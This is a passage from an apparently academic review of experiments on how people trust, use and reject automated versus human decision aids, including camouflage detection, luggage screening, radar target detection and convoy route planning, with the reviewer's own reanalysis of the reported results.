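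Memory for errors does not easily explain the 81% either, because these students had just seen the totals and did not need to remember how often the aid had failed. If they believed the totals, they knew that the aid was better and chose themselves anyway, which Beck and colleagues call an action error. Misjudgment probably played some part, because in a later experiment with the same task, feedback about the detector's superior performance (given after each slide, at the end, or both) reduced disuse. But a student who had accurate information and still refused the aid must have either doubted it or had another reason.

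One possible reason students refused the aid is that doing so cost them very little. Suppose a student made 40 errors in 200 slides and the aid made 20. On ten random trials, the student could expect eight correct decisions, worth $4.00, and the aid nine, worth $4.50. Refusing the aid would therefore cost the student an average of 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Many people would pay that to have their own work count, and some students might not have bothered to calculate the difference.

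Dzindolet and colleagues predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse. But under their own framework, people work harder when more is at stake and therefore depend more on themselves, which is a reason to expect more disuse. They also cite interviews with Gulf War soldiers who had turned off their automated systems. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so they don't show which prediction is right.

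Habit may also have influenced the students, who had already judged 200 slides themselves by the time they chose. Dzindolet and colleagues describe two studies by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Operators could run each of three subsystems by hand or automatically, and one subsystem occasionally failed. Once they had chosen a mode for a subsystem, they rarely changed it during that session, even after a failure. Lee and See note that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, and other influences could easily affect a choice made at the end of a long task.

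Low stakes and habit help to explain why most students chose to rely on themselves, but not why they chose the machine less often than the human, since both factors should affect both groups of students.

### What students wrote about their choice

If the schema explains the extra disuse of machines, students who turned the machine down should say that they had stopped trusting it. In one of the experiments, only 23% of participants said they made their choice because they trusted the automated aid less than they trusted themselves. Some of them may have overrated themselves from the beginning rather than lost trust because of the aid's errors. The finding would support the schema only if participants also gave distrust as a reason more often with machines than with humans.

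Other students gave reasons that had little to do with reliability. Among those who learned that the aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71% said they would not earn more by choosing it. They were right, and their choice was not disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense because the aid would not have helped them. But equal earnings gave them no reason to prefer themselves either. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on themselves gave these students an illusion of control.

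Some students also cited fairness. One wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do". Dzindolet and colleagues classify such reasons as a moral obligation to rely on oneself, and 24 of the students with human aids (43.64%) and nine of those with automated aids (16.67%) gave them.

This difference shows that many students refused an aid for reasons unrelated to its errors, so a refusal is not a reliable sign of lost trust. But it can't explain why students rejected machines more often than human aids. They felt the obligation more often when the aid was human, which should have led them to reject human aids more often. Something else must have counted against the machines strongly enough to outweigh this effect.

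The missing influence could be the schema, or it could be the belief that a machine will repeat its errors while a person may do better next time. People can hold that belief without expecting a machine to be perfect. Students might also have found a computer's decisions harder to understand, or enjoyed beating a computer more than beating another student. Their written reasons narrow the possibilities but don't show that the schema is the explanation.

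Students wrote their reasons after making the choice, so the reasons may not be accurate. Someone who chose their own answers out of pride might give a more respectable reason. Fairness comes to mind more easily when the alternative is to collect coupons for another student's work than when a computer program did the work. Part of the difference between 44% and 17% could therefore reflect the excuses available to students rather than their motives.

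### Watching the aid make mistakes

The schema explanation assumes that students lost trust because they saw the aid fail. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) examined that assumption in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, using three more studies of Cameron students looking for camouflaged soldiers. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err.

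In the choice experiments, students saw the aid's answer after viewing the slide, which could make its errors especially easy to see. When a soldier is standing in plain view, the student is sure of the answer, so an aid that then displays "absent" is obviously wrong. When a soldier is well hidden and the student misses him, the aid's correct "present" can look like a false alarm, and without feedback on each slide, the student can easily overlook that the aid was right.

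The effect can be large. Suppose a student is right on 80% of 200 slides, the aid is right on 90%, and their errors are independent:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 144 slides | 16 slides |
| Student wrong | 36 slides | 4 slides |

The student and the aid disagree on 52 slides, and the aid is right on 36 of them. A student who always believed their own answer would count all 52 as errors by the aid. They would conclude that the aid was right 74% of the time and that they had done much better, when it had made half as many errors as they had. Real students are less sure of their answers, since they know they guessed on some slides. But even a weaker tendency to believe their own answers would make a reliable aid look mediocre to them.

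A human aid with the same record would look just as bad in this calculation. The calculation can explain why people disuse aids in general and why feedback helps, but we need a further assumption about machines to explain why students disused them more than human aids.

Hiding the aid's individual decisions would remove these misleading disagreements. A student who learned only that the aid had made 20 errors and they had made 40 would have no memorable blunder to weigh against the totals. Students in the 2003 studies were in a similar position when they gave their favourable opinions at the start, since they knew about the aid but had not yet seen it fail. But operators usually need to see what an aid advises, so designers can rarely hide its decisions.

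Explaining the errors is more practical. A student who knows that a contrast detector can mistake a man-shaped shadow for a man can see why it went wrong on a particular slide and expect it to do better on slides without such shadows. This fits the fixed-cause account well, because a student who knows the cause of a fault needs to generalise less from it. It also fits the schema, because an explanation gives people a reason in advance not to expect perfection. A plain warning that the aid makes errors would lower expectations too, so comparing a warning with an explanation would help to separate the two accounts.

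Dzindolet and colleagues also found that explanations increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve it. A plausible reason for errors can apparently make people more forgiving without making them better at telling a good aid from a bad one. Because the aid in these studies was automated, the results don't show that students would have been any more forgiving of a person who made the same mistakes.

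### Advice before the answer

Students seemed to behave differently when the aid's decision came first. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) reports an experiment in which 91 students viewed 226 Fort Sill slides with or without an automated aid. The military was interested in devices that help gunners avoid firing on their own side by sending a microwave or laser signal that a friendly target returns.

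The aid was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and students received information about its reliability early on. After each slide they saw either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. They then had as long as they liked to decide for themselves. Their error rate was .27 when the aid was wrong, which Dzindolet counted as misuse, and .13 when it was right, which she counted as disuse. She found that misuse was more common at every level of reliability.

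In their framework, Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast with the coupon experiments to automation bias, the use of advice as a shortcut in place of careful searching. Advice can serve as a shortcut only if it arrives before the person answers. They call this evidence indirect because it comes from comparing separate studies.

But the error rates are poor evidence of overuse, because even someone who uses an aid perfectly will err more often when it is wrong. The table below shows what would happen if a student who is right on 80% of slides without an aid moved their criterion by the ideal amount after each message. It assumes that soldiers appear on half of the slides and that the aid's errors are independent of the student's. The last column shows the total error rate students would have had if the .27 and .13 applied equally to all three aids.

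| Aid's reliability | Ideal user's errors when the aid is wrong | Ideal user's errors when the aid is right | Ideal user's errors overall | Overall errors at .27 and .13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 14% | 19% | 19% |
| 75% | 43% | 7% | 16% | 17% |
| 90% | 68% | 2% | 8% | 14% |

The students' error rates almost exactly match those of an ideal user of the 60% aid. With the 90% aid, an ideal user would be wrong on two-thirds of the slides where the aid was wrong, but would still do better overall. Students who erred at the reported rates with the 90% aid would have been wrong on about 14% of slides, compared with 10% if they had copied every message, so they would have been using the aid much too little.

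The table probably simplifies what happened, since the error rates may have differed somewhat between the three groups. But Dzindolet and colleagues did not find that students depended more on the more reliable aids, so at least some groups must have relied on their aid too much or too little.

The experimenters used the students' confidence ratings to draw a receiver operating characteristic, a curve that shows how hits and false alarms change together as the criterion moves, and took the error rate to be one minus the area under it. That area is the chance that a random slide with a soldier gets a higher "present" rating than a random slide without one. If the .27 and .13 are errors of this kind, the same ideal-user model implies that students gave the aid about as much weight as a 56% reliable one deserves. The students look cautious whether or not the figures are errors of this kind.

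The two sets of results, one showing misuse and the other disuse, could differ largely because of the measures, even if a student's attitude to the aid never changed. A student might always give an aid some weight but less than it deserves. When advice comes with every slide, the student will err more often when the aid is wrong, and the experimenter will record more misuse than disuse. When the same student has to choose between their own answers and the aid's, they can't give the aid partial weight. They may well choose their own answers, and the experimenter will record disuse if the aid was better.

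The timing of the advice could still have its own effect. A person who has committed to an answer may defend it, and a person who has just read "present" may search for a soldier until they find something that looks like one. The existing comparison does not isolate this effect because it also changes the form of the decision and attaches money to one version. To isolate it, an experimenter would have to randomly assign students to see the advice before or after answering, and score both groups the same way.

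Seeing advice during the task does not reliably lead people to overuse it. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another human, and found high disuse of both advisers.

Dzindolet's experiment can't show whether misuse depends on the source label, because all the advice came from an automated aid. It also doesn't show whether students would have responded to reliability if they had learned about it differently. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that feedback after every slide might have had more effect than information given near the start, because students would have repeatedly seen how much better a 90% aid is than a 60% one.

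## Advice on every trial in luggage screening and target detection

The coupon experiments compared a purpose-built machine with an untrained student and recorded a single choice after the task. In a 2005 dissertation, Madhavan tested expert and novice versions of both the machine and the human, and gave participants advice on every bag, so their dependence could change as they learned how often the advice was right. Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann, who supervised the dissertation, published the experiments in 2007 as *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction with Decision Support Systems*.

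### Four advisers and 200 bags

In the first of two studies, participants rated the four advisers without having worked with any of them. They showed a bias toward automation, and their reliability ratings did not depend on the combination of source and pedigree. Their trust ratings, however, did not favour automation under every label.

This is better evidence for the schema's first claim than the 93% and 77% forecasts, because participants could compare a machine with a human of the same pedigree. But people can expect more from a machine than from a person without expecting the machine to be nearly perfect.

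In the second study, each participant screened 200 simulated bags with one of the four advisers. The adviser was right on 70% of the bags for some participants and 90% for others. A "novice" machine was a newly developed aid, and an "expert" machine was a tried and tested one.

Madhavan later ran a similar luggage task in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, using a description adapted from the 2007 one, which gives an idea of the procedure. Each X-ray image stayed on the screen for four seconds. The aid's message then appeared, participants said whether the bag contained a knife, and the computer showed whether they were right. One bag in five contained a knife.

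Two accounts give the main results of the second study. Madhavan mostly compares machines with humans, while Spain, in a review of earlier work, mostly compares expert aids with novice ones and also reports what happened over time. Spain's account is second-hand, although Madhavan sat on the committee that examined it.

| Comparison | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Novice machine and novice human | People depended more on the machine | Madhavan |
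| Expert machine and expert human | Dependence on the machine dropped relative to the human after errors | Madhavan |
| Expert and novice machine, both 70% reliable | People complied more with the expert at first, and more with the novice by the end | Spain |
| Perceived reliability when the aid was 90% reliable | Higher for the expert machine | Spain |
| Perceived reliability when the aid was 70% reliable | Higher for the novice machine | Spain |
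| Trust in machines and humans | Always higher in machines | Madhavan |
| Trust in experts and novices | Higher in experts | Spain |

The two accounts of trust are compatible, since people can trust machines more than humans and also trust experts more than novices. But only Spain's account includes the reversal between the expert and the novice machine, so that result calls for a little more caution than the rest.

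### Did a schema break down?

Spain describes the decline in compliance with the expert machine as a rapid breakdown of the perfect automation schema. On this reading, people expected the machine to be almost perfect, saw it fail, and stopped following it.

This explanation fits the expert machine well but not the novice machine, which made the same errors and still got more cooperation than the novice human. If people expected near-perfection from all machines, those errors should have reduced cooperation with the novice machine too. A defender of the schema could answer that the word "novice" had already removed the expectation. That seems reasonable, but it means that people expect near-perfection only from machines with a good reputation.

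The expertise account, in which people judge all disappointing experts harshly, also can't explain the results without some further difference between expert machines and expert humans. The human expert had the same pedigree as the machine and made the same errors, yet dependence on the machine dropped relative to dependence on the human.

The number of errors also matters. An aid that is right 70% of the time makes 60 errors in 200 bags, while one that is right 90% of the time makes 20. The students at Cameron University forecast about 14 errors in 200 slides, so even they would have found 60 badly disappointing. A collapse at 70% reliability therefore does not show that people expected a flawless machine.

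The 90% aid is a better test. Its 20 errors should have disappointed anyone who expected almost none, and quite early, because about two-thirds of participants would see an error within the first ten bags. Yet participants with this aid still thought the expert machine was more reliable than the novice one. That is easier to explain if they had expected a good machine rather than a nearly perfect one. It isn't decisive, because the errors could have greatly lowered their opinion of the expert machine and still left it above the novice.

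The trust ratings are also a problem for the breakdown reading. Participants depended less on the expert machine than on the expert human, but they still rated machines as more trustworthy than humans. Madhavan measured trust after the task, so the ratings can't show how far trust in machines had fallen. But it had not fallen below trust in humans, and such a reversal would have been strong evidence for the schema.

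Perceived reliability seems to have matched behaviour more closely than trust did. After the task, it depended on the combination of source and pedigree. At 70% reliability, participants rated the expert machine as less reliable than the novice one, and they also ended up complying with it less. People may have kept a favourable attitude towards machines in general while concluding that this one was wrong too often to follow.

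### Why the expert machine?

The large fall for the expert machine may have more to do with what "expert" means for a program. A human expert has credentials from years of earlier work that a poor session doesn't cancel. A program has little claim to the label beyond performing well, so 60 errors in 200 bags contradict it. People who find the label false might rate the aid lower than if nobody had praised it. This could put the expert machine below the novice one even if nobody had expected either to be perfect.

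The fixed-cause account, in which people expect a machine to repeat its errors, could also explain this pattern if people also assume that a tried and tested machine is finished and will probably keep its faults, while the makers of a newly developed one may still be working on it. People would then have the least reason to forgive the tried and tested "expert" machine.

Participants could also have been unsure of their initial opinion of the expert machine, since it came from a short description of an unfamiliar program. Their opinion could then have fallen this far without their giving errors extra weight. A quick recovery once the machine stopped making errors would suggest this, but the experiment couldn't test for one because each adviser's reliability stayed the same throughout.

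The result for novices is harder to interpret than the result for experts, because the two novice labels were meant to describe equal pedigrees and may not have done so. A novice human hasn't learned the job yet, but a newly developed machine could be the most advanced one at the airport. If participants thought of it that way, they had a good reason to depend on it more than on the novice human, and this would not show a preference for machines as such.

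Madhavan and Spain also disagree about how people reacted to the novice machine's errors. Spain concludes that people are more forgiving of novices. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan suggests that people with the newly developed machine were probably more sensitive to easy errors, such as missing a knife they spotted themselves, because their expectations were too low from the start and the errors confirmed them.

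Both interpretations could be true at different times. Early errors might confirm that a novice machine is poor, while later ones are unsurprising and do little further damage. But Spain reports that the novice machine was ahead by the end, which fits forgiveness better than extra sensitivity. Madhavan offers extra sensitivity only as a likely interpretation.

### How much should people follow a 70% aid?

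People who complied less with the 70% aid as the task went on may simply have been learning. The table below assumes that one bag in five contains a knife, as in Madhavan's later experiment, and that the aid is wrong equally often on bags with and without knives.

| In 200 bags | 70% reliable aid | 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| "Knife" messages | 76 | 52 |
| Share of these that are correct | 37% | 69% |
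| "Clear" messages | 124 | 148 |
| Share of these that are correct | 90% | 97% |

Nearly two-thirds of the weaker aid's "knife" messages are false alarms. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, a screener who gets such a message does best to pass the bag unless a bag with a knife is at least 1.7 times as likely as a harmless bag to produce the image. A screener who passed every bag would be right 80% of the time, which is more often than the aid.

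So participants who followed the 70% expert machine closely at first were relying on it too much, and their declining compliance was at least partly an improvement. People with the novice machine complied less at the start, so they had less excess compliance to correct. This explains why compliance with the expert machine fell more steeply, but not why it ended up lower than compliance with the novice machine. For it to end up lower, participants must have kept responding to the labels even after feedback on many bags.

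A drop in reliance, by contrast, would usually make people less accurate, because the weaker aid's "clear" messages are right about nine times in ten under these assumptions. The same description could therefore lower accuracy when the aid gives one kind of message and raise it when the aid gives the other, which a single score for dependence would not show.

In Madhavan's later experiment, students followed the 70% aid's "knife" messages 57% of the time and its "clear" messages 68% of the time. If the table applies to that aid, they stopped about a third of the bags it had cleared, although only a tenth of those contained knives. They seem to have relied too little on its "clear" messages.

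### A machine without a description

If people expect machines to be almost perfect by default, a machine with no description should benefit most from this expectation, and any mention of its weaknesses should lower it. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* comes close to testing this. Forty students screened 400 bags with an automated aid that was 70% reliable in one block and 90% reliable in the other. Half learned only that an automated system would help them. The other half read how it worked, how its makers had developed it, and that it was too new to have established its credibility.

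The students who read the cautious description trusted the aid more (6.90 against 5.59 on average). They also relied on it more when it was 70% reliable, agreeing with 74% of its "clear" messages compared with 63% in the other group. When the aid was 90% reliable, the description made no detectable difference to reliance. Compliance was also higher with the description (62% against 55%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

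The undescribed machine's lower trust ratings may not count against a default expectation of perfection, because students rated their trust only at the end of each block of 200 bags, after seeing at least 20 errors. Students given no description may have expected a great deal at first and then lost faith, while the others had been warned and so were less disappointed. A rating before the first bag would have shown whether expectations started high.

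Madhavan prefers a different explanation, that knowing how a system works gives people a sense of control over it. That would fit Dzindolet and colleagues' finding that students trusted an aid more when they knew why it might err. The description both warned about the system's credibility and explained its functions, so the experiment can't show which part raised trust. Either way, a description can increase people's dependence on a machine even when it includes a warning that the machine is unproven, so it is less surprising that a "novice" machine did well in 2007.

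### Expert and novice systems in radar images

Spain's own experiment isolated the effect of pedigree by using only automated aids. It began with 115 students at Old Dominion University, who acted as military analysts looking for enemy targets in simulated radar images. Enemy vehicles and soldiers faced left, and friendly ones faced right. Each image appeared for one second, and random noise made half the images much harder to read.

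The instructions described one group's aid, "CONTRAST DETECTOR", as a novice system from a small technical college, with algorithms that were "relatively ineffective in their attempts to detect enemy targets". They described another group's aid, "SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR", as an expert system that came from the nation's top military research firm and was already being used by the Department of Defense in the Middle East. Both groups read that their system might not always be correct. Before starting, they had to correctly answer questions about the description, including whether the system was a novice or an expert.

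In reality the two systems were identical. After each aided image, students saw a message that a target could be present, with the system's confidence given as 75%, 50% or 25%. These figures matched how often targets appeared in the corresponding images. A quarter of the trials had no message. Students then decided whether a target was present, rated their trust in the diagnosis, and learned whether their decision was correct. They gained a point for a correct decision and lost one for an error.

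Spain excluded nine students who had given the same answer throughout, which left 40 with each label and 26 who worked without any aid.

| | Expert system | Novice system |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the task (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 3.64 |
| Trust in individual diagnoses (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Trust after the sessions (1 to 7) | 3.31 | 2.84 |
| Perceived reliability | 57% | 50% |
| Compliance | 58% | 52% |
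| Criterion (c) | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| False-alarm rate | 51% | 45% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in perceived reliability, which fell just short (p = 0.06). Compliance here means the share of aided images in which students reported a target. Reliance could not be measured because the system never displayed a plain "no target".

An expert label can therefore raise trust in a machine before anyone has seen it work. The label accounted for about a quarter of the variation between students in initial trust. But even with its impressive military record, the expert system scored 4.82 on a seven-point scale, not far above the midpoint, and the novice system scored below the midpoint. Trust ratings don't measure how many errors people expect, but these scores are lower than I would expect from people who assume that machines are almost perfect. The novice description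 also openly disparaged the system, so part of the gap could come from students giving the answer they thought the instructions called for.

The criterion and false-alarm results show that the label also affected what students did. Those with the expert system needed less evidence before they reported a target. This matches the contingent criterion model's prediction if an expert label makes people give more weight to a message that a target could be present. The effect was modest, about six percentage points for both compliance and false alarms.

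### Did the expert label make disappointment worse?

Spain predicted that trust in the expert system would fall faster than trust in the novice one. Students rated their trust after each image, and these ratings declined slightly over the task, but Spain found no sign that they declined faster for the expert system.

Between the questionnaires before and after the sessions, average trust fell nearly twice as much for the expert system (1.51 points) as for the novice (0.80). Spain doesn't report a test of this difference, and the first questionnaire asked what the system was likely to do, while the later ones followed actual experience. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that people punish experts, because simple updating from a higher starting point would also produce a larger drop. People still trusted the expert system more after the sessions, though the gap shrank from 1.18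 points to 0.47.

Compliance also fell over time, but students followed the expert system more than the novice over the experiment as a whole. Spain notes that this contradicts the 2007 reversal. The effect of the label on compliance over time differed between clear and noisy images (p = 0.02). Spain does not break this interaction down, so compliance may not have changed over time in the same way for both labels under all conditions.

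Spain suggests that the display may explain the missing reversal. The luggage aid gave only "present" or "absent", while the radar system gave a level of confidence, and people may judge a machine less severely when it gives them more information.

Students may also have found it hard to tell from a single image that the radar system was wrong. If the system gives a 25% chance of a target, neither a target nor its absence shows a mistake, since a quarter of such images should contain one. They would need to track many images to discover that the system was better or worse than described. By contrast, an aid that displays "clear" over a visible knife is obviously wrong on that image.

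Students don't seem to have interpreted the confidence figures this way, though. Many said they thought the system was wrong when it was 50% or 25% confident, and they trusted its 25% diagnoses less than its 75% ones. They treated low confidence that a target was present as low competence. The system probably did look fallible to them, but for reasons that had little to do with the errors a conventional aid makes.

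The experiment shows that pedigree can change expectations while the source stays the same. No group believed that a human analyst was advising them, so the experiment can't show whether people would react differently to a human with similar credentials.

### When following the expert was sensible

Spain uses "over-compliance" to mean reporting targets more often than the system's confidence warrants. When the images were noisy and the expert system was 75% confident, students reported a target 82% of the time, and Spain took 75% to be optimal.

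That standard is too low for this condition. Students could barely tell noisy images with targets from those without, with a d′ close to zero. If an image provides no information and the chance of a target is 75%, the best policy is to report a target every time, which is right on 75% of trials. Reporting targets on a random 75% of trials is right on only 62.5%, and doing so at the expert group's rate of 82% is right on 66%. The expert label moved students closer to the best policy but also increased their false alarms.

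The label did not have this benefit at the other levels of confidence. At 50%, any rate of reporting targets gives the same expected accuracy on an uninformative image. At 25%, the best policy is never to report a target, and students with either label reported targets too often. Spain found no detectable difference in overall score between the two labels, as one might expect when the gains and losses are this small and partly cancel out. The aid also did not improve students' overall sensitivity, which averaged 0.29 with the aid and 0.31 in the group without it.

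Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, used the same task with 41 students and found that the expert label detectably changed compliance only for noisy images. At 75% system confidence, students reported a target on about 85% of noisy images with the expert system and 74% with the novice one. At 50% confidence the figures were 66% and 53%, and at 25% there was no detectable difference.

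It makes sense that people give more weight to a source's reputation when they can't check the advice themselves. This could also help explain why the effect of the expert label faded in the luggage task but not in the radar task. A knife in a four-second X-ray is often visible to the screener, who can then judge the aid directly. When a noisy radar image appears for one second, the aid's description is one of the few things a student can use to judge its advice, at least until the feedback arrives.

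### Other ways to raise expectations

Experimenters can also promise good performance without using the word "expert". Mayer (2008), in *The manipulation of user expectancies*, gave participants in a simulated warehouse a description that suggested high, standard or low performance from their automated system. According to Spain, those who expected it to perform well trusted and depended on it more, but the difference in dependence disappeared after the first session.

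The high-expectation group only lost its lead, as ordinary updating would predict. Spain sees this as another breakdown of the perfect automation schema, but a reversal like the one Spain reports from the luggage task would be more surprising.

In a 2008 luggage-screening experiment that Spain also describes, Merritt and Ilgen told some participants that their system was accurate, predictable and dependable, and others that it was inaccurate, unpredictable and prone to breakdowns. Trust predicted how often people used the system, and it depended more on how they perceived the system's characteristics than on its actual characteristics. A description could therefore have a lasting effect if it changes how people interpret the system's later behaviour, although experience evidently removed most of the effect in Mayer's warehouse.

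A description might also change how carefully people check the aid. *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005) separates deciding to use an automated system from deciding to monitor it for errors, in a study of 253 students who searched X-rayed luggage for guns and knives. Someone who believes a machine is excellent may use it more and watch it less, and so notice fewer of its mistakes. The schema predicts that high expectations make errors stand out, but people would have to be monitoring the aid to notice them.

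In a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra, people did seem to miss the errors of a supposed expert. Participants judged three law cases with a computer system that always gave the wrong advice and an attorney's notes that always contained the right answer. Many followed the computer anyway, and they reported less mental effort than those who relied on the notes. Dijkstra thought the system's advertised expertise had persuaded them. As Spain points out, no group had a novice system, so the experiment can't confirm this. But people have to recognise an error before it can disappoint them, and with only three cases and no obvious right answer, the participants had little chance to do so.

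### Errors that people could have caught themselves

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested whether the kind of error an automated aid makes matters more than the number of errors. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In their second, it made either misses or false alarms, and these occurred on difficult trials only or on both difficult and easy ones. Errors on easy trials reduced people's trust in the aid more than errors on difficult ones did, as one would expect if people judge an aid by how foolish its errors look.

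Spain's results offer some support for this account. Trust and compliance changed over time mainly with the clear images, where students could see more targets themselves and were probably better able to spot the system's failures. For example, when the system was 75% confident, compliance with clear images stayed at about 75%, then dropped to 63% in the last part of the task. The decline in trust did not depend detectably on whether students had the expert or the novice system. So in this experiment, students' ability to check the system seems to have affected trust over time more than the system's advertised expertise did.

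Easy errors could explain why people lost confidence in a 70% aid in the 2007 luggage task. They can't by themselves explain why people lost more confidence in the expert machine than in the expert human, because the label didn't change how visible the knives were. People would also have to excuse an obvious miss more readily in the human than in the machine. An experimenter could test this by giving all four advisers either easy or difficult errors, keeping the number of errors the same, and checking whether people lose more confidence in the expert machine than in the expert human only when the errors are easy.

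## Route planning with a human and an automated adviser

In the luggage and radar experiments, each participant had one adviser. Outside the laboratory, a person may have both a human and an automated adviser, and the two may disagree. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two planes that collided in 2002. Automated systems had told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The second pilot instead followed an air traffic controller, who said to descend and was apparently unaware of the other plane's path.

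Pearson and colleagues studied this kind of conflict with a task called Convoy Leader, in which participants choose a route for a military convoy using conflicting advice from a map and an intelligence officer. The task shows which adviser people side with, but much less about whether they expect either adviser to be nearly perfect.

### Three routes through a hostile city

Convoy Leader began as a way to study trust between people. Lyons, Stokes and colleagues (2009), in *Trust and decision-making*, thought researchers had concentrated on automation and neglected how people who work far apart come to trust each other. They planned to give participants a display of enemy zones and past bomb attacks, details such as the fuel each route required, and information from a local expert. Some participants would see and hear the expert, who would show either a lot of emotion or very little. Others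 would only hear the expert or read chat messages. In that plan, the display seems to have been part of the scenario rather than an adviser competing with the expert.

In the version that Pearson and colleagues used, the map shows three routes through a war-torn city, along with enemy territory and the sites of earlier improvised explosive devices. The map doesn't explicitly recommend a route, but the researchers treat the one with the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it as the map's recommendation. In a 30-second video, the officer recommends a different route, using information he obtained separately. Neither adviser supports the third route.

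Convoy Leader has no equivalent of the "knife" and "clear" messages, so researchers can't score compliance and reliance separately. They record which route a person takes and call this "reliance", but it is dependence in the broad sense. Taking the officer's route also means rejecting the map's, even for someone who thinks highly of both.

Participants also make very few decisions. Students in the 2016 experiment made one and then went straight to questionnaires, so they never saw either adviser succeed or fail. Such an experiment can't test the schema's claims about errors and recovery. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that people who take advice can often sense its quality and use good advice more than bad, but participants here have little basis for judging it without a track record.

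### Why people followed the human less when risk was high

Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, gave 40 people a route-planning task at three levels of risk, based on how open the routes were to attack. Participants followed the human aid less often when the risk was high, but their stated intentions to rely on the human or the automation did not differ.

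Lyons and Stokes suggest that people depended more on the automation in the high-risk decisions. That would fit a belief that machines are more accurate than people. Participants might go along with the officer when little is at stake, but turn to the source they think is more accurate when a mistake could be deadly.

The map could also have become more persuasive without any change in what people thought of machines. In the 2009 design, the researchers raised the risk by altering the number of bomb sites and the position of enemy forces, both of which the map displayed. As an invented example, suppose the best route on a low-risk map has two bomb sites and the officer's route has three, while on a high-risk map the numbers are six and nine. A participant who accepts the officer's route as long as it has no more than two extra bomb sites would follow his advice on the first map and reject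 it on the second, with the same opinion of both advisers throughout. This kind of rule would explain why people's choices changed while their stated intentions did not.

The result also fits the framework of Dzindolet and colleagues, who expect people to rely more on themselves when the stakes are high. A person who compares bomb sites on a map does much of the work alone, so it is hard to tell from their route whether they trust the automation or their own reading of the map. If a third route is available, they may not be following the map at all.

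Pearson and colleagues were also concerned that the officer's recommendations may not have been consistent across the three levels of risk. Because each person took part at all three levels, this could have changed how much they trusted him. Pearson and colleagues also thought that 40 participants gave the experiment limited statistical power. The lack of a difference in stated intentions is therefore especially hard to interpret, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

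### One decision by 126 students

For their own experiment, Pearson and colleagues recruited 126 undergraduates at North Carolina State University, mostly from political science courses. Some saw the map and video together, some the map first, and some the video first. After choosing a route, they rated their trust in both advisers, the risk in the situation and their workload.

More students chose the officer's route than any other, but the difference between the officer's route and the map's was not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a moderate preference. If all 126 students had chosen one of the two recommended routes, at least 75 would have had to choose the same one for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. With that many students, a true 60–40 preference would go undetected about four times in ten.

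The trust ratings gave clearer results. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn's *In Automation We Trust?* analyses three possible predictors of trust together, using data from what appear to be the same 126 students. The table gives each predictor's standardised coefficient, the number of standard deviations by which trust changes when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same.

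| Predictor | Trust in the officer | Trust in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.23 | Not significant |
| Workload | Not significant | −0.25 |
| General tendency to trust | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Students who saw more risk trusted the officer more, and students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Both relationships were weak, with each predictor alone accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. A general tendency to trust was a stronger predictor. It predicted trust in both the officer and the map, even though the questionnaire measuring it included statements about people, such as "I believe in human goodness".

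Pearson and colleagues present their result for risk as the opposite of what Lyons and Stokes found. I don't think the two results conflict. Lyons and Stokes changed the danger on the routes and recorded what people did. Pearson and colleagues asked students how risky the situation felt and compared those who gave higher and lower answers. A cautious student might see more danger than a relaxed one and also trust officers more. Both might still switch to the map if it showed more bombs. The students also rated the risk after hearing the officer, so those who believed him may have felt more at risk as a result.

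The workload result conflicts with an earlier finding that Pearson and colleagues cite. In a 2004 study by Biros, Daly and Gunsch, people with a higher workload relied more on automation. To explain the difference, Pearson and colleagues suggest that judging whether the automated tool deserves trust takes effort, which may outweigh the tool's benefits.

A simpler explanation is the format of the advice. The officer tells students which route to take, while the map makes them compare three routes themselves. Students who found the task hard probably found the map hard, and may have rated it lower for that reason. Pearson and colleagues concede that the map was "not true automation" because it did not explicitly take over the task. Their workload questionnaire also suited the task poorly, since it asked about physical effort and the task involved only a mouse and keyboard. Students' answers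 to its questions did not agree well with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such agreement, was 0.49).

The ratings can't show which adviser the students trusted more, because the two questionnaires were different and a score on one has no obvious equivalent on the other. The one about the officer came from research on trust within organisations and asked about his ability, benevolence and integrity. The one about the map had about half as many questions and included statements such as "I am wary of the system".

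### Special operations members

Students who have never planned a convoy may rely on advice more than people who have. *Leading the Convoy* compares the 126 students with 29 special operations members who were taking a course at a US Army base. The military participants' average age was 38, twice that of the students.

A larger share of the military participants than of the students took the third route, which neither adviser recommended (p = 0.011, against a threshold of 0.0125 adjusted for multiple comparisons). Smaller shares followed the map and the officer, but neither difference was significant. The military participants also reported less risk and a lower workload. The size of the difference in perceived risk is uncertain because the students' reported mean of 4.52 and standard deviation of 1.79 cannot both be correct on the five-point scale that Pearson and colleagues describe.

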